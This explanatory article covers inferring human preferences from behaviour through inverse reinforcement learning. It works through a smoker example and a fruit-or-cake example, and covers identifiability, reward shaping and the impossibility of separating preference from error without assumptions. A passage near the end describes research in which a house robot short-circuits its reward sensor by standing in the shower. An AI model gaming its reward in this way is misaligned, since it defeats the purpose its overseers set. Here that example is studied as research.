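# Inferring what a person prefers by treating behaviour as evidence about the brain

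## Choices, brains and preferences: the three inferences

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. Economists began studying it in the 1930s and AI researchers in the late 1990s, and the two fields now share much of their mathematics. It matters for AI because a system that acts on someone's behalf needs some account of what that person wants, and people can rarely give a full one. One proposal is to treat a person's choices as evidence about the decision process in their brain, and then infer their preferences from that process.

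A woman smokes every day and says she regrets it. An AI that manages her household has a year of records of when she smokes and what she buys, and it has to decide whether to add cigarettes to the weekly order. She may enjoy smoking and say she regrets it to please her doctor, or she may want to stop and be unable to. Her words don't settle which is true, because saying "I regret it" is also behaviour and has causes of its own. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use the same example to distinguish prediction from understanding, since a model could predict this person's actions well and still be wrong about what she values.

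### From cigarettes to what she cares about

The method goes from observed choices to a policy, then to a program in the brain, then to preferences, and finally to the things those preferences concern. This takes three inferences, each of which can fail separately.

The first inference is from choices to whatever produces them. A *policy* specifies what an agent does, or with what probability, in every situation. The AI has seen the smoker on ordinary mornings, but not on a twelve-hour flight or in the week after a doctor offers her a drug that removes the craving. Her policy covers those situations too, so even a perfect record of the past year gives only part of it. Her policy is in turn produced by her *source code*, the program her brain runs. Two smokers could have the same policy but different source code. One's brain might weigh pleasure against risk, while the other's starts moving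 her hand towards the packet at the smell of coffee, before any weighing happens.

The second inference is from the program to the preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. The smoker, for example, prefers a life without cigarettes to a life with them. AI researchers usually represent preferences as numbers. A *reward function* scores states and actions to represent what the agent wants. One candidate for the smoker gives a point for every cigarette, and another gives a point for every day without smoking. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the attempt to infer such a function from observed behaviour.

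Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the link between what a person wants and what she does a *planner*. It is a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. If the smoker really wants to stop, her planner turns that wish into a daily cigarette. A *decomposition* of her policy is a planner and a reward function that together produce it.

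More than one decomposition might fit. A reward function is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would single out one answer. Suppose the AI had the smoker's entire policy, including what she does on flights. If "wants to smoke" and "wants to stop but acts on craving" both still fitted, her reward function would not be identifiable from behaviour, and watching her for longer would not help the AI choose between them.

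The third inference runs from the preferences to the world. *Grounding* is the relation between a representation in the brain and the things it is about. Neuroscientists might find a quantity in the smoker's brain that rises whenever she lights up, and have good reason to think it registers something she wants. The quantity might be about nicotine, or about ten minutes away from her desk, in which case a nicotine patch would be no use to her. Economists have long faced a version of this difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to heat a room, build a shelter or carve a sculpture, and her purchase alone doesn't show which.

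### A smoker in three states

Most of the mathematics uses one model of the world, the *Markov decision process* (MDP). *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of economists' and AI researchers' methods, defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a discount factor between 0 and 1. A reward's value is multiplied by the discount factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 now if it is one step away and 0.81 if it is two steps away. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

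A toy version of the smoker needs three states and two actions:

| State | If she smokes, next comes | If she abstains, next comes |
|---|---|---|
| Craving | Satisfied | Craving (probability 0.9) or Free (0.1) |
| Satisfied | Craving | Craving |
| Free | Free | Free |

Two actions in each of three states give eight deterministic policies, but only the choice in Craving affects what happens. An observer who knows this table knows the whole MDP except the reward and the discount factor, which are both facts about the smoker.

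Suppose she gets one point for each cigarette she smokes in Craving and one point for each step she spends in Free. Starting from Craving, with a discount factor of 0.9, always smoking is worth 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3 points, and always abstaining is worth about 4.7, so she smokes. If the discount factor rises to 0.95, which makes her more patient, smoking is worth about 10.3 and abstaining about 13.1, so she quits even though her reward function hasn't changed. If she then values each cigarette at two points, smoking is worth about 20.5, against 13.1 for abstaining, and she smokes again. Even assuming she makes no mistakes, an observer who sees only that she smokes cannot tell impatience from a stronger liking for cigarettes.

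### Why not copy her?

An AI could learn to do what the smoker does without working out what she wants. Researchers call this *imitation learning*. Rawat and Rust note that it has the advantage of working from pairs of states and actions without assuming that the actions were good. But an AI that copies the smoker will buy cigarettes even if buying them is a mistake.

Copying a person's behaviour also fails in new situations. Suppose a pharmacy starts selling a treatment that raises the chance of moving from Craving to Free from 0.1 to 0.9. The smoker's history doesn't cover this treatment, so a copy of her habits would have her keep smoking. If we redo the calculation for the impatient smoker, with one point per cigarette, one point per free step and a discount factor of 0.9, abstaining is now worth about 8.9 points, against 5.3 for smoking. She would therefore take the treatment and stop,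 even though she is no more patient than before. The reward function still applies in the new situation because it is a cause of her old behaviour rather than a summary of it.

Economists infer preferences for the same reason. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate had varied so little that past behaviour could not show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated alternatives. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on fuel left most Danes better off, raised more revenue and reduced carbon dioxide emissions. According to the survey, the largest known published application of IRL is in Google Maps, where engineers inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Both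 cases suit this kind of inference fairly well, because drivers and car buyers may sometimes make mistakes, but few of them drive a route every morning that they wish they could give up.

Armstrong and Mindermann add two more reasons for preferring a reward function to a copied policy: the AI may need to outperform the person, and people may need to understand what the AI is aiming at. Asking the person directly helps, but Evans and colleagues observe, in slides for a talk on their work, that people act on preferences they cannot report in quantities. For example, someone can plan a detailed holiday without being able to say how many euros a sea view is worth to her.

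Inferring a reward function is also risky, because a wrong one transfers to new situations as readily as a right one. An AI that copies the smoker will buy about as many cigarettes as she does, but one that wrongly concludes she loves smoking and tries to serve her better than she serves herself may buy more, and may not tell her about the treatment.

### Bayes' rule with an unknown planner

An AI that is unsure of the smoker's reward function can keep several candidates in play and weigh them by Bayes' rule:

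P(R | π) ∝ P(π | R) × P(R)

The *prior*, P(R), is the probability the AI gave to reward function R before learning her policy π. The *posterior*, P(R | π), is the probability it gives R afterwards. The *likelihood*, P(π | R), is the probability that a person who wants R would follow π.

That term hides the difficulty. How probable is it that someone who wants to stop smoking smokes every day? It depends on how well she turns wants into actions, in other words on her planner. Armstrong and Mindermann write the dependence out as a sum over all the planners she might have:

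P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

Each term takes one planner p, asks how probable the policy would be for a person with that planner and that reward function, and multiplies by the probability that she has that planner. Without P(p), a prior over planners, the sum has no value, and Bayes' rule has nothing to work with. (The formula also treats planner and reward as independent. If people who want to stop tend to have less self-control than people who don't, P(p | R) must replace P(p), and the AI has to assume more still.)

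The three-state smoker is small enough to work through by hand. Her policy π is to smoke in Craving and abstain elsewhere. Allow two reward functions, one that gives a point per cigarette (she wants to smoke) and one that gives a point per step in Free (she wants to stop). Allow two planners. With one she acts on her wants and picks the best action for her reward function. With the other she acts on craving and smokes in Craving whatever she wants. Where the action makes no difference, both planners abstain. The probability of π is then:

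| | Acts on wants | Acts on craving |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to smoke | 1 | 1 |
| Wants to stop | 0 | 1 |

Let q be the prior probability that she acts on craving. The sum for "wants to smoke" is 1 × (1 − q) + 1 × q, which is 1. For "wants to stop" it is 0 × (1 − q) + 1 × q, which is q. Because she talks of regret, let the AI begin with a probability of 0.8 that she wants to stop. Bayes' rule gives

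P(wants to stop | π) = 0.8q / (0.8q + 0.2)

An AI that assumes people nearly always act on their wants, with q = 0.1, calculates a probability of 0.29 that the smoker wants to quit, and orders the cigarettes. An AI that assumes smokers mostly act on craving, with q = 0.9, calculates 0.78 and looks for a treatment. The decision changes at q = 0.25. Both systems started from the same policy and the same prior over her wants, and neither made an arithmetic error. Observing her for longer would not resolve their disagreement, because the calculation already assumes that both know her complete policy.

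In this example, her smoking is never evidence that she wants to stop. If the AI had started at even odds, the posterior for "wants to stop" would be q/(1 + q), which is at most one half. All the evidence that she wants to stop came from her words, and the planner prior determined how much the smoking weakened it.

Many IRL methods avoid the sum by choosing a single planner in advance, usually one that acts on the person's wants except for random slips. This is a strong assumption for the smoker. Suppose the slips are independent and happen one time in ten. Each cigarette is then nine times as likely if she wants to smoke as if she wants to stop, so each one multiplies the odds that she wants to smoke by nine. An AI that started with odds of a million to one that she wanted to stop would conclude at the seventh cigarette that she more likely wanted to smoke. Evans and colleagues object to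 this treatment of error because human mistakes are often systematic, and a method that treats them as noise will infer that a person strongly prefers what she repeatedly does by mistake.

The AI might estimate q from other smokers, but then it needs to know which of their cigarettes were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function and any policy, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. They conclude that the inference also needs a *normative assumption*, a claim about what counts as preference or error, which observation alone cannot supply.

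### Where the idea came from

The economists' version of the inference began as an attempt to do without the mind. Samuelson (1938), in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*, complained that his colleagues had discredited utility, a numerical ranking of outcomes, as a psychological quantity but kept "vestigial traces" of it in their theories. He proposed to start from choices instead. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another would have cost her no more, she has revealed a preference for the first. Samuelson (1948), in *Consumption Theory in Terms of Revealed Preference*, described the consumer as a "guinea-pig" whose market behaviour reveals a pattern of preference, "if there is such a consistent pattern". If this is read strictly, as a definition of preference, the smoker prefers cigarettes because she buys them, and her regret is irrelevant. According to the Stanford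 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not adopted this strict reading, and most now treat preferences as psychological. Samuelson may not have adopted it either. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues from the early papers and the dissertation that by mid-1938 Samuelson already advocated ordinal utility, which ranks outcomes without measuring how much better one is than another.

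In AI, the problem dates from Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms for it. Two are for an observer who has the entire policy, and the third is for the more realistic case of an observer who has only a sample of behaviour. Ng and Russell wanted to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what reward function a natural system is optimizing. Evans (2015), in *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, combined this work with the economists' work and with psychologists' research on how people infer one another's mental states, and treated human error as a central difficulty.

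Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, which amounts to giving the smoker a perfect planner and setting q to zero. Even so, they found that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. The set always includes the function that assigns zero reward to everything, because every choice, including smoking, is then equally good.

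## What choices determine when the decision rule is known

Ng and Russell's zero reward function no longer fits most behaviour once the AI is given the information that people choose somewhat randomly, and less randomly when more is at stake. Suppose the AI is given the exact rule for the smoker. It then has her planner and only has to infer her reward function. Nobody is in this position with a real person, whose rule may be different or unknown. But this is the most favourable case, so it sets an upper limit on what choices can reveal.

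### The softmax rule

Economists and AI researchers usually assume the *softmax* rule:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ)

The sum runs over all the actions a′ she could take in state s. Q(s,a) is the worth of taking action a in state s, including what follows:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Here r is the reward, β is the discount factor, and p(s′|s,a) is the probability that state s′ comes next. V(s) is the value of being in state s before choosing an action there, and equals σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ). The number σ measures how random her choices are. As σ falls towards zero, her probability of taking the best action approaches one, and as σ grows, all actions become almost equally likely.

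Under this rule, choice frequencies measure gaps in Q. Dividing the formula for action A by the formula for action B and taking logarithms gives

Q(s,A) − Q(s,B) = σ log(π(A|s) / π(B|s))

If the smoker chooses A over B 73 percent of the time, A is worth about 1σ more to her than B, because the natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is 0.99. If she chooses A 88 percent of the time, the gap is about 2σ. A zero reward function predicts an even split, so it no longer fits a person who smokes 73 percent of the time.

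The AI has to get σ from somewhere other than the choices, because doubling both σ and every reward leaves the predicted choices exactly the same. An AI that assumes twice the randomness therefore infers rewards twice as large. For one person this only changes the units. The scale matters when the AI weighs the smoker's wish for a cigarette against her flatmate's wish for clean air, because overestimating the randomness of her choices would make her wants look stronger than they are.

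The two fields explain the randomness differently. According to Rawat and Rust, economists assume that the person always takes the best action, but an observer can't see everything that affects her, such as a bad phone call. If these unseen influences follow the extreme value distribution, a particular bell-like curve, the softmax formula follows exactly. AI researchers usually derive the formula by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the agent's actions are. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own choices. Both explanations give the same probabilities, so the results below hold for either one. In the economists' version, however, even the smoker's rarest choices are not mistakes.

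### Three numbers that her choices leave open

The softmax rule can also be written as σ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Substituting the definition of Q and solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

Suppose the AI knows everything on the right side of the formula except V. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proved that, for any choice of value for each state, the formula gives exactly one reward function that has those values and produces the observed policy. The AI therefore can't learn anything about V from her policy.

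The smoker's world has three states and two actions, so there are six unknown rewards. Her policy gives one independent number per state, because the probabilities of smoking and abstaining add up to one. Three equations for six unknowns leave three numbers undetermined, and these are the values of the states Craving, Satisfied and Free. In general, one number per state is undetermined, however many actions there are.

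For a worked case, let σ be 1 and the discount factor 0.9. The smoker lights up 73 percent of the time in Craving and half the time in the other two states, where her action doesn't affect what comes next. (Smoking half the time when free of craving is an odd habit, but it keeps the arithmetic short.) Setting V to zero everywhere gives the rewards of a contented smoker. Setting the value of Free to 20, and the others to zero, gives those of a trapped one:

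| Reward for | Contented smoker | Trapped smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking in Craving | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| Abstaining in Craving | −1.31 | −3.11 |
| Either action in Satisfied | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Either action in Free | −0.69 | 1.31 |

The minus signs don't matter, because adding a constant to every reward changes no choice. The contented smoker mildly prefers smoking to resisting and would be no happier without the craving. The trapped smoker finds resisting much more painful, but each step in Free is worth two points more to her than a step in Satisfied. Abstaining gives her a one-in-ten chance of reaching a state worth 20 points, and that chance is worth 1.8 points after discounting. Resisting also hurts her exactly 1.8 points more than it hurts the contented smoker, so the two differences cancel and both smoke 73 percent of the time.

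The contented smoker's rewards are the logarithms of her choice probabilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from the fact that if a policy gives every action some chance, its logarithm is a reward function that fits it perfectly. A perfect fit to someone's behaviour is therefore no evidence that the AI has found what she wants.

### When the ambiguity matters

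Moving from one of these reward functions to the other is called *potential shaping*, after a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell. In each state s, the change adds V(s) to the person's reward and subtracts the average discounted V of the state she moves to next. One step later, the V of that next state is added to her reward, which on average cancels the subtraction. Over her whole future, only the V of her starting state remains, and her actions can't change it.

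Every plan therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the differences between plans don't change. For both smokers, starting in Craving, always smoking during a craving beats never smoking during one by about 5.2 points. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves this equality for any two policies, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay fixed. An AI that only compares plans within the smoker's present world doesn't need to know which smoker she is.

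If the pharmacy sells the treatment that raises the chance of getting free from 0.1 to 0.9, both policies have to be recomputed. The contented smoker still smokes 73 percent of the time in Craving, but the trapped smoker smokes about 5 percent of the time. The AI's year of records fits both predictions equally well, and the AI has to determine which is right before it can decide whether the treatment is worth her money.

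The predictions differ because the trapped smoker's reward function treats the extra 1.8 points of pain as a fixed penalty for resisting. Suppose it were instead an 18-point penalty for becoming free. At a one-in-ten chance of becoming free, the expected penalty is also 1.8 points, but the treatment raises it to 16.2, and she carries on smoking as before. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this kind of shaping, which adjusts the reward for moving from one state to the next, leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. We cannot rule out from her old choices that she dreads success, though few people would believe it of a smoker.

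Economists call this danger the Lucas critique, after a 1976 paper by Robert Lucas. People's decision rules change when government policy does, so a model of the old rules mispredicts the new ones. Cao and colleagues cite the critique as a reason to look for the specific reward rather than any reward that fits the behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a robotics example from Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), in which a simulated four-legged ant that had learned by imitation failed completely after the researchers disabled two of its legs. The ant developed a new crawling gait when it was given the reward recovered by Fu and colleagues' method, which tries to separate reward from shaping.

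Whether the ambiguity matters therefore depends on what the reward function is used for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) turned this into a general method in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons between whole trajectories, they worked out which changes to the reward function leave the data unchanged, and which of those also leave the result of a given task unchanged. If all of them do, the AI can use any reward function that fits the data, but otherwise it needs other data.

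### Watching her in more than one environment

One remedy is to observe the same person when her actions have different effects. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments can be enough to determine the reward function up to an added constant. Each environment has its own V, so for the smoker there are six unknown values. But the reward is the same in both, so the formula for r must give the same answer in each environment for all six pairs of state and action, which gives six linear equations. The environments have to differ enough for these equations to have only one solution, apart from the constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how this method can fail. If shaping the reward one way in the first environment and another way in the second can produce the same function, no amount of data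 from the two will identify the reward.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a test a computer can run. T₁(a) and T₂(a) are the tables of transition probabilities under action a in the two environments, and I is the identity matrix. For each action, they put I − β₁T₁(a) and I − β₂T₂(a) side by side, then stack the results for all the actions on top of one another. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank of the stack, the number of independent equations in it, is one less than twice the number of states.

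For the smoker, that means a rank of 5, but her behaviour before and after the treatment gives a rank of only 4, because in Satisfied and Free both actions have the same effect and their equations repeat. The AI learns how much she values Free relative to Craving, so it can tell the contented smoker from the trapped one. It cannot learn the value of Satisfied, because it could add any number to the reward for being in Satisfied, subtract 0.9 times that number from the reward for lighting up, and predict the same behaviour in both environments. It therefore cannot tell whether she enjoys the cigarette or the calm that follows it. A nicotine patch that sometimes took her from Craving to Satisfied without a cigarette would let the AI separate the two, and her behaviour in all three environments would leave only the constant undetermined.

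Comparing people who have the same tastes but different patience can also help. Rolland and colleagues showed that two discount factors in one environment suffice if the actions' effects differ in enough ways. The smoker's actions have different effects only in Craving, so comparing her with an equally keen but more patient smoker in her present world would not be enough. The comparison would be enough if combined with the records from before and after the treatment. The adjustment that hides the value of Satisfied cancels out only at a discount factor of 0.9, so it would change the predictions for a smoker whose factor is 0.95.

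Some features of a person's reward can't be inferred from their choices in any environment. Rolland and colleagues proved that the reward can't be identified, however many people are observed, if the state includes something that evolves independently of everything else, such as the weather or the stock market. Suppose the smoker is happier on dry days, whatever she is doing. Her choices would be the same if she were happier on wet ones. This doesn't matter for an AI that does her shopping, but it would for one that was choosing a city for her to live in.

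Real choice frequencies also have sampling error. Cao and colleagues point out that if the environments are very similar, small errors in the measured policy can become large errors in the inferred reward. All these proofs also assume that she wants the same things in each environment. If a drug that removes the craving also dulls her enjoyment of cigarettes, the comparison mixes two reward functions.

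The AI doesn't always need to know the full reward. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which behaviour in two environments is enough to act optimally in a third. For example, after seeing the smoker with and without the treatment, the AI can predict how she would respond to a treatment that works half the time, because the unknown value of Satisfied doesn't affect that response.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments for the demonstrations. This suits a robotics laboratory, where changing an object's weight or friction is easier than getting more of a skilled operator's time. Their algorithm first tries each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. In each later round, it picks the environment whose demonstrations would be most informative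 about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that affect behaviour. They proved that the worst loss from acting on the inferred reward in any of the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how random the expert's choices are. If the learner misjudges this randomness, a further error remains, in proportion to how far the expert falls short of optimal.

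### Assumptions in place of experiments

An AI that cannot change the smoker's circumstances can instead assume part of the smoker's reward function. Economists usually do this by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, as Rawat and Rust describe. This adds one equation per state, as many as there are free numbers, which determines the rest of the reward function.

The result depends heavily on the anchor. If the AI assumes that abstaining is worth 0 to the smoker in every state, it calculates from the 73 percent that smoking in Craving is worth 1.0 and a step in Free is worth nothing. If it assumes instead that abstaining is worth 2 in Free and 0 elsewhere, it calculates from the same 73 percent that smoking in Craving is worth 2.8. The first anchor assumes that abstaining is no more pleasant without a craving than with one, which is much of what the AI was trying to find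 out. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", since a model with the wrong anchor still fits behaviour perfectly.

Some anchors are easier to defend. Rawat and Rust report a study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of people who read fiction in paid instalments. The anchor there is the assumption that a reader who gives up on a story gets nothing further from it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalizes the method, so the AI only needs to know the average reward of some mixture of actions in each state. In medicine, for example, it could take that average from recorded outcomes under standard care.

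Assumptions about the form of the reward can also help. Kuno Kim and colleagues (2021) studied people working to a deadline whose reward function stays the same throughout. With one step left, a person has no future to consider, so her choices reflect immediate rewards. Comparing them with her earlier choices shows how she values later states. Their theorem covers deterministic environments, and requires that she can reach every state and that the states don't repeat in a fixed rotation. If she alternated between home and work whatever she did, adding a point to every step at home and subtracting 1/β points from every step at work would not change her behaviour. Cao and colleagues extended the result to environments that involve chance, provided that the actions are varied enough. However, the AI has to watch many runs up to the deadline, and a smoker has no obvious deadline.

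If a person's tastes can change from day to day, the ambiguity recurs at every step. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) look for the reward function that fits the behaviour with the fewest changes over time, and they give an algorithm that finds it exactly. They also search for rewards built from as few features as possible. Both rules favour simple explanations, which may not be true of a given person. Someone who changes her mind every week, for example, would look steadier than she is.

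Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the softmax rule. They suppose that the AI has several imperfect demonstrators and, for each one, an upper limit on how far that person falls short of the best possible behaviour. Each limit excludes some reward functions, so the remaining set can only shrink as demonstrators are added. If the demonstrators are varied enough, it can shrink to rewards that favour the best behaviour even if nobody demonstrated it. The set still contains useless reward functions, such as one that gives the same reward everywhere, so the method needs a further rule for choosing among them. Someone also has to supply the limits, which for the smoker means saying in advance how badly she is serving her own interests.

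### The same problem in economics

Economists encountered this problem before AI researchers did. In the 1980s they began fitting *dynamic discrete choice* models, in which a person repeatedly picks from a short list of options while considering future consequences. These models are softmax decision processes of the kind described above. Rawat and Rust trace the finding that choices do not uniquely determine the reward to work by Hotz and Miller in 1993, Rust in 1994, and Magnac and Thesmar in 2002.

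The economists' version is harder because they count the person's discount factor and beliefs among the unknowns. The smoker acts on what she believes her chances are, and she may be wrong. With three states, it takes twelve numbers to describe her beliefs about what follows each of the six pairs of state and action. Six rewards and a discount factor bring the total to nineteen unknowns, while her policy provides only three numbers. She may smoke because she likes cigarettes or is impatient, but she may also badly want to stop and wrongly believe she has no chance of succeeding. In that case, information would help her more than a treatment.

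Most studies assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which the researcher can then estimate from data. Researchers often simply choose a value for the discount factor, but Rawat and Rust cite results that identify it under further conditions. Abbring and Daljord (2020) showed that choices can identify the discount factor if expectations are rational and the reward function obeys certain restrictions. Yao and colleagues (2024) showed that the choices of people with different planning horizons can reveal both rewards and discount factors.

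When the reward is obvious, researchers can instead infer beliefs from behaviour. A professional tennis player serving wants to win the game, so Anderson and colleagues (2025) fixed the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss and inferred the servers' beliefs about where to aim. They concluded that these beliefs were distorted. An economist who assumed rational expectations would have had to explain the same serves by odd preferences.

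These models can still predict well. According to Rawat and Rust, Todd and Wolpin (2006) fitted one to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group changed its behaviour. This is good evidence that the assumptions were about right for that change, but weaker evidence about the reward function itself, because Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) proved that some predictions about new circumstances are the same for every reward function that fits.

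### Google Maps

The route planner in Google Maps shows how much an AI can do without a unique reward function. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) models the world's roads as a decision process with 200 million states. Most of the work was making the calculation feasible. The reward function has 360 million parameters and was trained on 110 million trips. It assigns a penalty to each stretch of road, and the route planner looks for the route to the destination with the smallest total penalty.

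They counted a route as correct only if it matched the driver's actual route exactly. They compared their method with choosing the fastest route, adjusted by hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from about 43 to 50 percent of trips, a relative gain of 15.9 percent. For mopeds and scooters, which they tested in a handful of cities, the relative gain was 24.1 percent.

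The engineers acknowledge in a footnote that many reward functions would produce the same trips, but this hardly matters for their use. The road network stays much the same from day to day, and the planner only compares routes within it. Reward shaping is harmless in that case. A new destination changes the problem, but the engineers handled that by assuming that road costs stay the same and that arriving ends the trip at no further cost.

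The learned rewards are a poor guide to what drivers value. One version of the model gave every stretch of road its own adjustable reward. In Nottingham, it learned a large positive reward for a short stretch with a gate across it. This reward offset an error in the map, which listed the road as private even though the gate is never closed. In the test cities, about half of the improvement in driving routes came from adding these individual rewards to a model of general features such as distance and surface. Each one could reflect a preference, a mistake in the map or something the engineers didn't measure, and the planner works equally well in all three cases.

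The model also did worse when the engineers applied preferences learned in one region to another. They warn that some learned rewards will not reflect what users want, because the trips are imperfect evidence. Their measure of success cannot detect this, because it scores how well the model matches the roads people took, regardless of why they took them.

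## Why choices alone cannot separate preference from error

So far, the AI has inferred the smoker's wants from her choices by using what it knew about her planner, which was either the softmax rule or at least a limit on how badly she serves her own interests. Nobody can give an AI the correct rule for a real person, so it has to infer the planner and the reward function together. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't determine both, and argued that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help.

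Their setting gives the AI more information than a real observer would have. The AI knows how the world works and knows the person's entire policy, which they take to be deterministic. A state can include the whole history up to that point, so the policy also covers what she would say if questioned and what she would do if the pharmacy began selling a new treatment. Experiments would teach the AI nothing new, because it can already predict their results.

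A simpler example than the smoker shows the problem. A woman eats twice a day, always choosing fruit over cake at noon and cake over fruit at night. An AI with this information is about to take over her ordering, and its goal is to order what she would like best.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any reward function and any policy, some planner leads from the first to the second. The proof is short because one such planner returns that policy whatever reward function it receives. Suppose the eater, who picks fruit at noon and cake at night, wants nothing but cake. A planner that outputs those choices regardless of her wants connects that reward function to her behaviour, and it would connect a love of fruit to it equally well. By the same theorem, any planner that can produce her policy from some reward function also fits. Her behaviour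 therefore rules out only planners that could never produce it, such as one that picks cake at every meal whatever she wants.

When the AI knew the smoker's planner, her policy left one number per state undetermined, and watching her in a second environment removed some of that ambiguity. If the AI doesn't know the planner, it can't determine any of the numbers from her policy. A second environment doesn't help, because a planner whose output doesn't depend on her wants can produce her behaviour there too. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that facts about what is don't imply any conclusion about what ought to be.

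There may be no way of ordering that does tolerably well whatever she wants. *Regret* is the total reward she would get from the best possible policy minus what she gets from the AI's. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a limit on how low regret can be kept in a related problem. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reading. If any reading might be false, the robot can't tell whether the false one is the reading for the shower or the reading for baking cakes. They proved that, whatever the robot does, its worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem to a person's unknown planner, which distorts her wants as the faulty sensor distorts the reward.

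The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Choose the reward function R for which the best and worst policies are furthest apart, and let their totals be M and m. The largest possible regret is then M − m. Suppose the AI's own policy earns G under R. If the person wants −R instead, every total changes sign, so the AI earns −G and the best policy earns −m. The AI's regret is M − G in the first case and G − m in the second. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of it or more. (Everitt and colleagues use 1 − R as the opposite, because their rewards run from 0 to 1.)

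If each of the eater's meals can score anything from −1 to 1, the largest possible regret is 4 points a day. An AI that chose every meal by coin toss would have an average regret of at most 2 points a day, whatever she wanted. By the theorem, no way of ordering meals can guarantee less regret. So without any assumption about her planner, even complete knowledge of her behaviour gives the AI no better guarantee than tossing a coin.

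Everitt and colleagues call their theorem unsurprising, since a sensor that can fail in any way has no connection to the true reward. One reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought that extending the theorem to preferences took little work, and that the paper's new and important part was about simplicity.

### Four simple explanations of two meals

Researchers call such results no-free-lunch theorems and usually get around them by favouring simple hypotheses. "The sun rises every day" and "the sun rises every day until next Tuesday" fit the past equally well, but the second takes longer to write down. *Kolmogorov complexity* makes this idea of simplicity exact by measuring the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs an object. A simplicity prior typically halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit.

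The simplest planner and reward function that fit the eater's behaviour may not be the right ones. Suppose she always wants fruit but is too tired at night to resist cake. Call the planner and reward function that describe this the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann construct four other pairs that fit her behaviour. Three are *degenerate*, and the fourth reverses the sensible pair. They use the negative of a planner p, written −p, which flips the sign of every reward and then does what p would do, so −p(R) = p(−R).

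| Pair | Her reward function | Her planner | Best menu for her (noon, night) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 1 for fruit, 0 for cake | Picks the higher reward at noon; takes cake at night whatever she wants | Fruit, fruit |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Takes fruit at noon and cake at night whatever she wants | Any |
| Greedy | 1 for fruit at noon or cake at night, 0 otherwise | Picks the higher immediate reward | Fruit, cake |
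| Anti-greedy | −1 for fruit at noon or cake at night, 0 otherwise | Picks the lower immediate reward | Cake, fruit |
| Reversed | −1 for fruit, 0 for cake | Picks the lower reward at noon; takes cake at night whatever she wants | Cake, cake |

All five pairs predict fruit at noon and cake at night every day. But two meals with two options each allow only four menus, and each of the four is best under at least one pair.

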